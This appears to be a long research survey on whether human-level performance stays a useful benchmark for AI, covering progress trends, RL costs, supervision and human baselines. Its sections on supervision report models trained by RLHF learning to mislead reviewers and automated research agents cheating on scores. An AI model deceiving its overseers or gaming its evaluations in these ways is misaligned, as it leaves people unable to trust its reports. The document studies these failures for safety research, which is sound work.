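This is a good answer for skills that many copies can practise and whose results a machine can check, but it is much weaker elsewhere. The commenter makes an exception for winning a war, since nobody can send a thousand copies of a model to fight a thousand different wars. The group would also have to build good exercises without much human help, although people who build such exercises today say the work depends heavily on scarce experts.

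In Wang and colleagues' experiments, small models learned single operations and could then combine them in chains, so developers may not have to train every task separately. But some of those models got worse at things they already knew, and a group that trained its members on one new skill after another would have to prevent such losses from building up.

If Patel is right, the most important human standard is how quickly people learn something new, and a model could prove theorems far better than any mathematician and still not meet it. When he wrote the essay, he thought machines might need another five to ten years to match people at learning on the job. He expected AI to have an enormous impact once they did, because billions of copies could share what each had learned.

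## Does progress slow near human level?

If AI still depends on what people can write or demonstrate, progress should slow as systems reach the best human performance. If training on problems has ended that dependence, reaching that level should have no particular effect on the pace of progress.

In an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Toby Ord expects progress to slow near human level under one kind of training but not another. He expects reinforcement learning to take a system past human level "without even a kink in the learning curve", as it did with DeepMind's Atari and Go programs. He expects models that learn mainly from human data to slow down near the top of the human range, much as a poor country grows quickly while it can copy richer ones and more slowly once it has caught up. Current models learn both ways, so we can't tell from his reasoning alone whether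 their progress will slow.

### How long machines took to pass people

AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, studied how long machines took to get from beginner level to the top of the human range at several tasks. The best-documented case is chess, covered in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020). In 1957, a program had an Elo chess rating of roughly 800, about that of a beginner. It took about 49 years to cross the human range, until a program called Rybka reached 2902 in 2006 and passed Garry Kasparov's 2851. AI Impacts didn't choose 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat Kasparov, then the world champion, because winning one match doesn't show that a program is stronger overall.

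Go programs took more than 30 years to cross the range from human beginner to top player, according to *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go* (Grace, 2020). Programs were better than beginners by 1987, and in May 2017 AlphaGo beat Ke Jie, then the top-ranked player, in a three-game match. Three games are weak evidence, but AlphaGo Zero went on to beat the same version of AlphaGo 89–11. Grace reasoned that if the May version could have won more than 11% of its games against Ke Jie, AlphaGo Zero would have won more than half. AI Impacts (2020) reported that programs for English draughts also took over 30 years to cross the human range.

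StarCraft AI took about 20 years to progress from beginner to high professional level. *Time for AI to cross the human range in StarCraft* (Korzekwa, 2020) counts from the game's release in 1998, when simple programs could apparently already beat new players, to December 2018, when AlphaStar beat a strong professional 5–0. That result doesn't show that AlphaStar could beat the best players. Many observers also complained that it won because it could control the game faster and more accurately than any person. Korzekwa thought they were mostly right (*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans*, 2019).

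AI crossed the human range much faster in image recognition. In the ImageNet contest, a system gets five guesses at what a picture shows. Five people tried the task informally for AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in ImageNet* (2020), and the median person was right 81% of the time. A program beat that in 2012. Three years later, another beat a person who had practised on hundreds of images and was right 94.9% of the time.

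The board games count against the argument, common before this work, that AI would cross the gap between an ordinary person and a genius almost overnight because that gap is tiny on any objective scale. Weak human players may be close to the worst possible players, which would make the human range very wide. A program can also calculate far better than people but judge positions far worse, so its overall play can stay within the human range for years.

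But a long crossing isn't a slowdown. To find a slowdown, we have to compare the speed of progress before and after machines passed people, and chess allows this because Elo ratings have no maximum. By July 2020 the best program had a rating of 3558. The average gains were

$$\frac{2902-800}{49}\approx 43 \quad\text{and}\quad \frac{3558-2902}{14}\approx 47$$

points a year. Progress was slightly faster above human level than below it. The later gains were large, too, since a player with a 656-point advantage should score about 98% against the weaker one.

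These figures are rough. The 1957 rating comes from a graph whose sources AI Impacts couldn't find, and programs earn their ratings largely by playing each other, so the human and machine scales may not match exactly. Averages over two long periods could also hide a pause of a few years.

Even a perfect record of progress in chess wouldn't test whether imitation causes a slowdown, because chess programs improved mainly through faster computers and better search. Those gains didn't come from people, so there was no reason for them to run out at human level. AlphaGo and AlphaStar started from human games, but both then improved through self-play. AI Impacts' *Range of human performance*, a list of these studies, includes no language model. These cases show that the human range can be wide, which affects how much warning people get, but they don't test Ord's prediction about human data.

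### Why scores can flatten when ability doesn't

ImageNet is the closest thing to a test of this, since the systems learned from pictures that people had labelled. AI Impacts found that accuracy kept rising after 2015, but more slowly, which fits Ng's rule of thumb that progress slows once machines surpass people. However, a system that is right 95.5% of the time has only 4.5 percentage points left to gain, so its progress might have slowed anyway.

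Suppose a system's ability $a$ rises by one unit a year, and its score on a test of difficulty $d$ follows an S-shaped curve that test designers often use:

$$\text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(a-d)}}.$$

| Year | Ability minus difficulty | Score | Gain over the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 | 12% | |
| 1 | −1 | 27% | 15 points |
| 2 | 0 | 50% | 23 points |
| 3 | 1 | 73% | 23 points |
| 4 | 2 | 88% | 15 points |
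| 5 | 3 | 95% | 7 points |
| 6 | 4 | 98% | 3 points |

If experts score 88% on a test, a system that matches them can gain at most 12 more points, so its progress soon seems to slow sharply even if its ability is rising as fast as before. This false plateau will often appear near human level because people usually write questions that experts can answer, so experts score near the top of the scale.

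Converting each score $s$ to $\ln\frac{s}{1-s}$ can correct for the cap by turning the S-curve back into a straight line. The best ImageNet systems were right 71.8% of the time in 2010, 84.7% in 2012 and 95.5% in 2015. In percentage points, the yearly gain fell from about 6.5 to 3.6. On the corrected scale, it rose slightly, from 0.39 to 0.45. The correction depends on the curve having the assumed shape, and it doesn't fix errors in the test. If 3% of the labels are wrong, even a perfect system will score only 97%.

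### Recent models on a scale without a ceiling

AI models tend to reach the ceiling of a benchmark within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining results from many benchmarks, so that harder tests can still measure progress once models have mastered the easier ones. On this scale, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150.

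Epoch AI fitted straight lines to the scores of models that set a record on release. Reasoning models, which developers train with a lot of outcome-based reinforcement learning, have advanced by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024. Other models had advanced by 6 points a year. If anything, progress has recently sped up.

A straight line could hide a slowdown near its end, but the scores show no clear sign of one. The record rose from 136.6 for o1-mini in September 2024 to 150 for GPT-5 eleven months later, and then to 162.5 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Both periods work out at about 15 points a year. Splitting the data at o3, in April 2025, gives about 18 points a year before and 13 after. That difference is weak evidence of a slowdown, because it depends on where we split the data and each score could easily be off by two or three points.

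Models without much reinforcement learning might be a better test of imitation. The best of them gained about 3 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then sped up to about 11 points a year from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-4.5 in February 2025, although some may have trained on text from stronger models. The series ends there because Epoch AI counts every later model as a reasoning model, so we don't know whether progress would have slowed after that.

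The larger problem is that no ECI score corresponds to human level. o4-mini, which scores 146, did about as well on FrontierMath as the average team of students and experts at MIT, but it was presumably far better than people at recalling facts and far worse at running a business. If AI slows down in each field only after passing the best people there, an average across fields will barely show the slowdown. For example, if progress in each field slowed by a third at that point, and AI reached that point in a tenth of the fields each year, overall progress would fall from 14 points a year to about 13.5 in the first year.

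Even a slowdown in every field at once could be hard to see. In Forethought's example of a one-time delay, a step that would have taken four months takes six, so progress runs at two-thirds of its normal speed. The ECI record would then rise by about 9 points a year instead of 14. At that rate, it would take around nine months to fall to the bottom of the range Epoch AI expects from its trend, and by then the six-month slowdown would be over. The ECI is better suited to detecting a long plateau. The expected range for the end of 2026 is 166 to 176, so a record below 166 at that point would suggest that progress had slowed, but it wouldn't show the cause.

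### Are the gains getting more expensive?

Scores can also rise steadily because developers are spending more on each additional point. If so, progress will slow when they can no longer increase their spending.

Ord argues in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* that reinforcement learning has this problem. Much of his evidence comes from two charts that OpenAI published with its o1 model. When o1 used 100 times more computing power to answer AIME questions, its score rose from about 20% to 80%. When OpenAI used 100 times more for reinforcement learning, the score rose from about 33% to 66%. The second gain is roughly half as large, so matching the first would take four tenfold increases in computing power for reinforcement learning instead of two, which gives Ord's figure of 10,000.

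Companies could afford such increases at first because reinforcement learning was a tiny part of the cost of training. If it uses 1% as much computing power as pretraining, a tenfold increase raises the total from 1.01 times the computing power of pretraining to 1.1 times. A second tenfold increase raises it to 2 times, and a third to 11 times. Ord therefore expects most further gains from this kind of training to come from letting models think for longer, which makes every use of them more expensive.

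Epoch AI agrees that harder tasks often need longer answers, but doubts that they will stay expensive. In April 2025, o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to reach 27% on FrontierMath. In December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, but the total cost still fell by a factor of about three. Epoch AI estimates very roughly that costs generally fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At the faster rate, a job that costs $50,000 when a model can first do it would cost $500 two years later. Some of this apparent decline may not be real, because small models that learned from larger ones do especially well on benchmarks and seem more brittle elsewhere.

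Epoch AI also thinks the charts are weak evidence. OpenAI left the numbers off the axis for computing power, and better training methods can change the slope. In one study of smaller models, scores rose more than twice as steeply with a newer method as with GRPO, the algorithm behind R1-Zero. If frontier developers have doubled their slope, Ord's 10,000-fold increase in computing power would shrink to 100-fold.

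In the eight months after Ord made his argument in October 2025, the ECI record rose by about 12 points, so rising costs hadn't yet slowed the growth in scores. But the ECI doesn't measure what a model costs to run, and Ord could reply that companies achieved the gains by having their models produce longer answers, which cost more.

Rising costs, like the inefficiency of reinforcement learning, aren't tied to human level, so they make a future slowdown harder to interpret. If budgets ran out just as models were passing the best experts, progress would slow near human level even if human data weren't the cause.

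Ord also worries about breadth. DeepMind found that training its Atari system on one game usually made it harder for the system to learn another, and one of its programs was superhuman at Go but couldn't play noughts and crosses. Pretraining, by contrast, covers almost everything people write about, and users of GPT-3 and GPT-4 kept finding abilities that OpenAI hadn't known about. In his essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Ord hypothesizes that there will be fewer such surprises as reinforcement learning takes over, and that gains on the benchmarks companies aim for will mean less. If he is right, the ECI could keep rising while progress slowed on everything developers don't train for.

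### The Goodhart singularity

*The Goodhart Singularity* (Reed, 2026) makes a more sweeping version of this argument. It is named after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good one once people aim for it. Many forecasters expect AI that automates AI research to become superintelligent in every field soon afterwards. Reed thinks AI improving itself inside a data centre would only appear to become superintelligent, because it would be getting better at tests.

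Reed argues that getting good at most things takes practice, and that AI companies lack the data for their models to practise on. Programmers leave behind their code, which is one reason models are so good at programming. For most other work, the internet has descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing it. Reed points out that Claude can write convincingly about strategy in the board game Dominion without playing the game very well. He argues that a model that learned from far fewer examples wouldn't solve this, because many tasks have no examples at all.

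Reed doesn't think simulation can fill the gap. Automated AI researchers would have only a test to judge whether a new model was really better at, say, running a restaurant, and tests can mislead even in programming. Software maintainers would have rejected almost half of the solutions that passed automatic grading on the SWE-bench coding benchmark. Simulation also can't supply information that doesn't exist until people act, such as the preferences customers show when they choose between real products.

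Reed concludes that superintelligence in most fields will have to wait until companies use AI throughout the economy and collect data from that use. On this view, progress could stall well below human level in fields that lack feedback and go far past it in fields that have it. A steady rise in the ECI is not evidence against him, because he predicts high scores along with poor performance outside the laboratory.

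Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) offers some support. In July it introduced EBR-bench, which uses a complex board game to test whether AI systems improve by attempting a hard task repeatedly. Early results suggested that they struggle to do so. But this difficulty also slows Reed's own route to superintelligence, since using AI more widely helps only if the systems or their developers can learn from the results.

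Reed warns that his claims are bombastic and calls the one about missing data partly a guess. A commenter under the essay raises two objections. The first is that neural networks sometimes "grok" a problem, switching quite suddenly from memorising examples to applying a general rule. Something similar might happen with the ability to handle new tasks, and data from a few fields could then be enough. The second is that companies could start with industries where AI is easy to introduce, such as online software, and get plenty of experience there cheaply.

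Reed's account of evolution seems to me to prove less than any other part of the case. He considers whether automated researchers might invent a way for AI to learn on the job, so that it could pick up any skill after leaving the data centre. He doubts they could because, unlike evolution, they would have no varied set of real problems to test it on.

But people learned chemistry and company finance, even though evolution never selected them for skill at either. Experience with one set of problems can evidently produce a learner that copes with very different ones, and AI systems can train on games, mathematics and software.

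Reed's argument also barely applies to dangers that depend on code. He accepts that programming is an exception, partly because AI companies use their own coding tools and see the results. He infers that policymakers may be paying too much attention to how companies use AI internally. Yet OpenAI's Astra reached the company's Critical level in cybersecurity, a field where a program can check whether an attack works.

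### Who has the data

An experiment could distinguish between these explanations. Researchers would choose a task with no maximum score, such as making a program run faster, and measure how well the best experts do. They would then train two series of models with steadily more computing power, one only to imitate experts and the other also with rewards for results. If human data is the limit, the imitation-only models should level off near the experts' performance, while the models also trained with rewards should keep improving. If both series level off, the cause is probably the difficulty of the task or the cost of training.

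Researchers have partly tested in games whether progress slows near human level. Zhang and colleagues' chess models stopped at a rating of around 1,500 when they imitated players of about that strength, while AlphaGo Zero passed the best human Go players without stalling at their level. No comparable public experiment seems to exist for frontier language models. Epoch AI tracks their scores, but only the developers know how much computing power and human data went into each gain.

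Outside reviewers have seen some of that information. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that the report's survey of model use provided little evidence about the overall level of risk. The problems included the sample size and the framing of the questions, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys. METR also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could speed up research substantially before automating all of it.

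In November 2026 METR published its own assessment of how fast AI research was accelerating at Anthropic. According to a summary by Globaia, METR saw no clear bottleneck in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months, and considered the risk of even faster acceleration significant. This is evidence against an imminent slowdown from a shortage of human data, at least at Anthropic. But METR's estimate is subjective, and its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the work. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster.

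## Does human supervision fail at human level?

No matter how developers train a system, people still have to judge whether its work is good and whether the system is safe to release, and their judgment is human-level by definition. This may be the strongest safety reason for keeping the benchmark, because it applies even if AI progress does not slow down at human level.

People can be better or worse at checking work than at doing it. A system could outperform every mathematician and still write proofs that a student can follow. Another could be a mediocre programmer but write far more code than anyone has time to read. Supervision depends on how well people can check the work, with whatever help they have, so it could fail before a system reaches human level at a task or long after.

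### Checking and doing

In their 2018 plan for reward models, Leike and colleagues assumed that judging a result is easier than producing it for many tasks, such as summarizing. Factoring 8633 takes some searching, but checking the answer, 89 × 97, takes one multiplication.

Leike and colleagues noted that the assumption can fail for yes-or-no questions. If a system outputs only that 8633 isn't prime, checking the answer takes as much work as finding it. They proposed asking for an explanation too, such as "it equals 89 × 97," which is easy to check.

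| Work | How people can check it | Where supervision is likely to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Factoring a large number | Multiply the factors | Far above human level |
| Formal proof | Run a proof checker, then read the statement it proves | Far above human level, if people understand the statement |
| Short program with thorough tests | Run the tests | Above human level |
| Answer about a long document | Find and read the relevant passages | Below human level, if reviewers are short of time |
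| A million lines of ordinary code | Read samples and run tests | Possibly below human level |
| Judgement that a new AI system is safe | Weigh many indirect results | Unclear, since experts may already judge this badly |

Programs are easier to check than to write partly because people can run them. *An attempt to steelman OpenAI's alignment plan* quotes an open question about whether checking is still much easier than writing when reviewers worry that a program might do damage and so have to examine it before running it.

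### What a verifier leaves for people to judge

A verifier can judge millions of attempts that no person will read, but people still have to decide what counts as correct. Leike and colleagues describe this as separating what a system should achieve from how it achieves it. Outcome-based training leaves only the second to the system.

A program can pass every test and still delete a customer's files if no test checks for that. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) imagine a superhuman assistant that writes a million lines of very complicated code. Its users would want to know whether the code does what they intended, whether it is safe to run and whether the assistant answers questions about it honestly. Unit tests might answer part of the first question and very little of the other two.

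Verifiers therefore reduce the number of judgements people make, but each judgement matters more. A rater who misjudges one answer adds a little noise to training, whereas a gap in a programmer's test affects every attempt the test scores.

### Wrong answers that look right

Human supervision can fail with quite weak models. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied two language models with 7 billion parameters each. One read passages of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. The other wrote programs. Both were then trained by reinforcement learning with rewards that approximated human judgement.

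The team hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and 10 students with programming experience, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could test it. Both groups earned more for correct judgements, and neither knew whether an answer came from the model before or after reinforcement learning.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Reviewers' error rate | Share of wrong answers they approved |
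|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward from general chatbot preferences | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Questions, reward from ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After training, the models' answers were hardly more accurate, but reviewers approved more of them. In one case the reviewers were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than chance. They spent slightly longer on each program than before and wrote slightly more tests, so they weren't making less effort.

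The question-answering model had become better at inventing statistics and at arguing consistently for a wrong answer. The programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the reviewers' tests. In one example, the reviewers' tests caught the untrained model's incorrect program, which passed 58.3% of the full set of tests, but missed the trained model's incorrect program, which passed only 26.8%.

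None of this required superhuman ability. People working without a time limit had supplied the correct answers to the reading questions, so the reviewers could probably have judged much better with more time. Supervision failed because three minutes wasn't long enough to check the argument against the passage.

The programming result also shows that replacing raters with a verifier isn't enough to solve the problem. Wen and colleagues rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests because their reviewers typically wrote only two or three simple tests, so the verifier was about as thorough as a hurried reviewer. The team also tried rewarding true correctness, which for programming meant passing an average of 34 tests per problem that people had designed without time pressure. With this reward, the models became more accurate and misled reviewers far less often.

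The study covered only two tasks and small models that are now old. It doesn't show how experts would do if they had a day for each answer, but few developers could afford that much expert time for every answer they use in training.

### Weak supervisors, strong students

Supervision might still work if a model could infer what people were trying to teach it from their flawed judgements. Burns and colleagues at OpenAI tested this by using a small model in place of the human supervisor.

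They first fine-tuned the small model on correct answers to a task. It then labelled new examples, with some mistakes, and a much stronger model trained on those labels. For comparison, they also trained the strong model on correct answers to see how well it could do. They measured success by the "performance gap recovered":

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{supervisor's score}}{\text{best possible student's score}-\text{supervisor's score}}.$$

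Suppose the supervisor is right 60% of the time and the strong model could reach 90% if trained on correct labels. A student that copies the supervisor exactly, mistakes included, also scores 60%, so its PGR is 0. A student that scores 75% has recovered 15 of the 30 missing points, so its PGR is 0.5.

Burns and colleagues trained stronger models in the GPT-4 family (students) on labels produced by weaker ones (supervisors). On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap between their supervisor's performance and what they achieved when trained on correct labels. With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, the median was only about 25%, but it rose to nearly 80% when training also reinforced the student's own confident predictions. On chess puzzles, students of the weakest supervisors recovered almost nothing. Training a series of models, each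 only somewhat stronger than its supervisor, worked better.

The results were worst on the task most relevant to RLHF, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer. Students usually recovered about 10% of the gap on that task, and almost never more than 20%. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly for superhuman models without new methods.

When student models were much more capable than their supervisors, they often improved early in training and then got worse as they learned to copy the supervisors' mistakes. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025), a later theoretical analysis, likewise found that a good result depends on a fairly good supervisor and on not training the student too long.

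These experiments may make the problem look easier than it is. The strong models were trained on a lot of text by people who were good at the tasks, so a few poor labels may have been enough to bring out what they had learned. A superhuman ability might be harder to bring out, especially if it came from reinforcement learning without human examples. Burns and colleagues also warn that future models may imitate human mistakes more easily than these strong models imitated a small model's mistakes, because future models will have learned so much about how people behave.

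### Helping people to check

Another approach, scalable oversight, is meant to improve the human judgements themselves. In a debate, for example, two models argue for different answers in front of a judge. Suppose the question is what the primes below 20 sum to, and one model answers 77 and the other 78. If they disagree only about whether 1 is a prime, the judge can settle the question without adding anything up.

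In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards, an improvement that chance is unlikely to explain (p = 0.028). On related subtopics, accuracy rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this is no evidence of a real improvement (p = 1.0). When weaker language models acted as judges, debate helped in some settings and hurt in others.

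Even after the debate, people were wrong about two-fifths of the time. The study also measured improvement over people's earlier beliefs, which is a low standard because they might have done as well by asking a good model. *Confirmation bias* (2025) used the tougher comparison, with people who could ask a model, in two studies and found that its simple forms of assistance gave no overall advantage. It reports no known published test in which human judges did better with a special method than by freely consulting a modern frontier model.

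Assistance has worked better when the main difficulty was the amount of reading. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check court files with and without an AI assistant that cited the documents. For the legal requirements that needed the most searching, the assistant reduced errors by up to 62% and time by up to 34%. The students could already do this kind of work, so the study doesn't test supervision of superhuman systems. But it suggests that such assistance could fix some failures that occur below human level, such as reviewers not having time to read a passage.

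*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) describes a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues that measured oversight in four games, including a debate and a search for hidden flaws in code. For a given difference in strength between overseer and system, debate had the highest success rate, but success fell in every game as the system became stronger. This suggests that supervision becomes steadily less reliable as systems improve, rather than failing suddenly when they match their overseers.

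People can also read the reasoning a model writes before it answers, though developers report that this reasoning is becoming harder to rely on.

### A researcher at roughly human level

Some safety plans need AI to spend time near human level. In 2023, OpenAI wrote that people "won't be able to reliably supervise AI systems much smarter than us". It proposed to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and run it on a vast scale to work out how to align superintelligence. Jan Leike, who led the project with Ilya Sutskever, said in AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) that OpenAI had committed 20% of the computing power it had secured to the project and was aiming for mid-2027.

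The plan depends on a period when AI is good enough to do useful research but people can still check the results. OpenAI said in *Our approach to alignment research* that it believed evaluating alignment research was "substantially easier than producing it", and Leike made the same argument in *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach*. If he is right, this period could continue well after AI becomes better than people at research, but otherwise it could end before AI is much use. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research* that some kinds of alignment research are easier to evaluate than others.

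Leike later helped test the idea at Anthropic. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave the problem from Burns's experiments to nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6. Two human researchers had spent seven days adjusting earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents worked for another five days, at a total cost of about $18,000, and reached 0.97.

Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method also recovered 94% of the gap in mathematics and 47% in coding. But it produced no statistically significant improvement when the company tried it on Claude Sonnet 4 with its production systems. Some agents also tried to cheat. In mathematics, one noticed that the most common answer was usually correct, so it ignored the weak supervisor. People found and disqualified such entries.

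### Anthropic's test on ten failures

A larger test followed in August 2026. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models, including deception, agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs and complying with disguised harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 read the literature, proposed training methods and tested them, with about half an hour of training per attempt. The agents could see one another's results and work for up to 48 hours.

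The score combined three to five benchmarks. If a method closes a fraction $c_b$ of the gap between the original model's score and a perfect one on benchmark $b$, its overall score on $n$ benchmarks is

$$\left(c_1c_2\cdots c_n\right)^{1/n}.$$

A method that closes 40% of the gap on each of three benchmarks scores 0.4. A method that closes 80% of it on two benchmarks and none on the third scores 0, although its ordinary average would be 53%, so an agent couldn't succeed by concentrating on the easiest benchmarks.

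For all ten failures, the agents' top method also improved behaviour on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models up to 4.7 times larger. Twenty-eight people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety proposed methods for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The agents beat the best human idea in all seven cases, after an average of 6.4 hours.

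Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a fair comparison. The people couldn't see how their ideas performed and then improve them, while each of the agents' results was the best of about 150 attempts, which favours lucky scores. The researchers also classed 39 of the agents' 1,601 methods (2.4%) as cheating. In most of these cases, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged model to try to get a higher score. The study reported none of the 39 as successes.

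In a further experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve a more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours, that version scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the model Anthropic released. This is closer to what OpenAI's plan requires, where each system helps to align a stronger successor. But the two models were almost equally capable, and the audit covered only behaviours that Sonnet 5 had been trying to fix.

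The study is good evidence that AI can do some alignment research at or above the level of experienced people. It is much weaker evidence on whether people can supervise that research, because the team chose problems with ready-made measures of success. A blog version, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, explains that "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" determined whether a fix worked. People still had to choose the ten failures and decide which benchmarks measured them well. According to the study, agents would have nothing to work towards if a failure was too new or rare to have a benchmark.

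### Research that no benchmark can score

Much of alignment research lacks such measures. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute argue that a plan like OpenAI's could go badly wrong even if the AIs doing the research aren't trying to deceive anyone. They point out that the plan must eventually produce an estimate of how likely the next system is to be pursuing a hidden goal. Researchers can't check this estimate by releasing the system in a dangerous situation and watching what it does, so they have to rely on indirect tests and judge how much each one shows.

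They also have to combine the results. Suppose a researcher starts out thinking there is a 50% chance that the next system has a hidden goal. Ten papers then report reassuring results, each twice as likely if the system has no such goal. If the papers are independent, the chance of a hidden goal falls to

$$\frac{1}{1+2^{10}}\approx 0.1\%.$$

If all ten papers depend on the same doubtful assumption, they may provide no more evidence than one, and the chance is still $1/(1+2)$, or 33%. Every paper could be correct given its assumptions while confidence in the overall conclusion was far too high. AI systems that do research could make this worse by producing a huge number of papers with the same blind spots, since copies of one model have the same training.

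Bowkis and colleagues expect AI's mistakes to be harder to find than people's. Training on human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they miss, much as it did in the reading and programming experiment. Some mistakes may also be unlike any a person would make. For example, an AI doing research might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing to the model under test that it was being tested.

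This argument is mostly about future research, and it isn't clear how large these errors would be. Some of them would also occur without AI. Bowkis and colleagues accept that people's own alignment research contains undetected mistakes, and they note that 19th-century physicists widely believed in a "luminiferous aether" that carried light until experiments and a new theory changed their minds. Supervision of this kind of work may therefore be poor already, well before AI exceeds human researchers. But a single mistaken safety judgement about a powerful system might be catastrophic, whereas physicists could be wrong for decades without serious harm.

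Bowkis and colleagues suggest measuring the problem with questions that experts can answer but other people can't. Non-experts would judge an AI system's work with different kinds of help, and the experts' answers would show how often the non-experts were right. Researchers could also have one team hide errors in a collection of AI-written papers and see which review methods find them. Both experiments could use existing models, so developers could learn how much their reviewers miss before a superhuman system exists.

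## Can systems still be measured against people?

People may still be useful for measuring how capable a system is, even if they can no longer check its work. Researchers can time people on a set of tasks, or record how many they get right, and then give a model the same tasks. What researchers learn depends on which people they chose, what resources those people had, and how far the model's score is from theirs.

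### Building a human baseline

To build a human baseline, researchers must decide whom to recruit, how to pay them, how much time and which tools to allow them, and how to combine their scores. Each choice can change the result. In the FrontierMath competition at MIT, the same set of answers gave human scores from 13% to 52%.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a standard for reporting tests of AI models' chemical and biological abilities. It lists what a developer should disclose about its human baseline, including how many people took part, their qualifications, how the developer recruited them and what resources they had. The developer should also report any differences between the human test and the model's. A developer without a baseline should explain why a comparison wouldn't be appropriate or feasible.

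Pay and instructions affect how hard people try and what they aim for. Someone paid a flat fee has a reason to finish quickly, while the reviewers in Wen and Zhong's study of misleading answers earned more for correct judgements. Researchers should ask people to hurry if they want to know how long a task takes, but should probably give them plenty of time if they want to know how well people can do it.

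The ARC-AGI puzzles show how easily the wrong human score can distort a comparison between AI and people. These visual logic problems are easy for most people but used to be very hard for AI models. OpenAI's o3, a 2025 model that newer ones have long since overtaken, scored 87.5% on one version. The average worker on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, scores about 76% on the puzzles meant for training and 64% on the harder ones meant for evaluation. Comparing o3 with the training score instead of the evaluation score wrongly cuts its lead from about 24 points to 12.

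o3's lead over the average worker was also expensive. It attempted each puzzle 1,024 times, at a cost of about $3,000 per puzzle, while a person can solve one for around $5. An employer and a safety researcher could therefore reasonably disagree about whether o3 had reached human level.

A later version, ARC-AGI-3, tests how efficiently a system learns to act in an unfamiliar environment. According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, found that GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer on average. Astra scored 99.9% overall with a specialised software layer that rival developers can't use, but 62.7% with the neutral software the foundation offers for every model. A fair comparison therefore has to control the system's tools as carefully as the people's.

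### Superhuman compared with whom?

The best chess programs have a rating of about 3,700, far above both the average serious player, at about 1,500, and the best human, at about 2,837. In other fields, the result can depend on which people we compare a system with. In 2017, a program called CheXNet detected pneumonia on X-rays better than three of the four radiologists in a study, but worse than the fourth. It was also better than 99% of people, since fewer than 1% are radiologists.

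Four radiologists is also a very small sample. If CheXNet were better than only half of all radiologists, it would still beat at least three out of four chosen at random about 31% of the time.

For some abilities, it isn't clear what to measure. A system might be better than any fundraiser at getting people to donate $5 but hopeless at persuading them to enter drug rehabilitation. Its average score on the two tasks would be a poor predictor of whether it could manipulate a government official.

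A high score can also hide how fragile an ability is. George (2017), in *What Can the Brain Teach Us About Building Artificial Intelligence?*, tested a DeepMind program that had played the Atari game Breakout at a "human level". Even a change in screen brightness badly damaged its play, though it wouldn't have affected people at all. George wanted researchers to reserve "human level" for tests that require learning from a few examples, coping with conditions unlike those in training, and handling new tasks. ARC-AGI-3 partly meets these criteria, although its organisers point out that closed, predictable puzzles don't capture the complexity of the real world.

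A test doesn't stop being useful when models pass people, however. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied when 60 language benchmarks lose their ability to tell the leading models apart. They compared the best score $s_1$ with the fifth-best $s_5$, using the index

$$S=\exp\!\left[-\left(\frac{s_1-s_5}{\text{SE}}\right)^2\right],$$

where SE is the uncertainty in the difference between the two scores. If the difference is tiny compared with the uncertainty, $S$ is close to 1 and the benchmark can no longer rank the leaders. If the difference is twice the uncertainty, $S$ is about 0.02.

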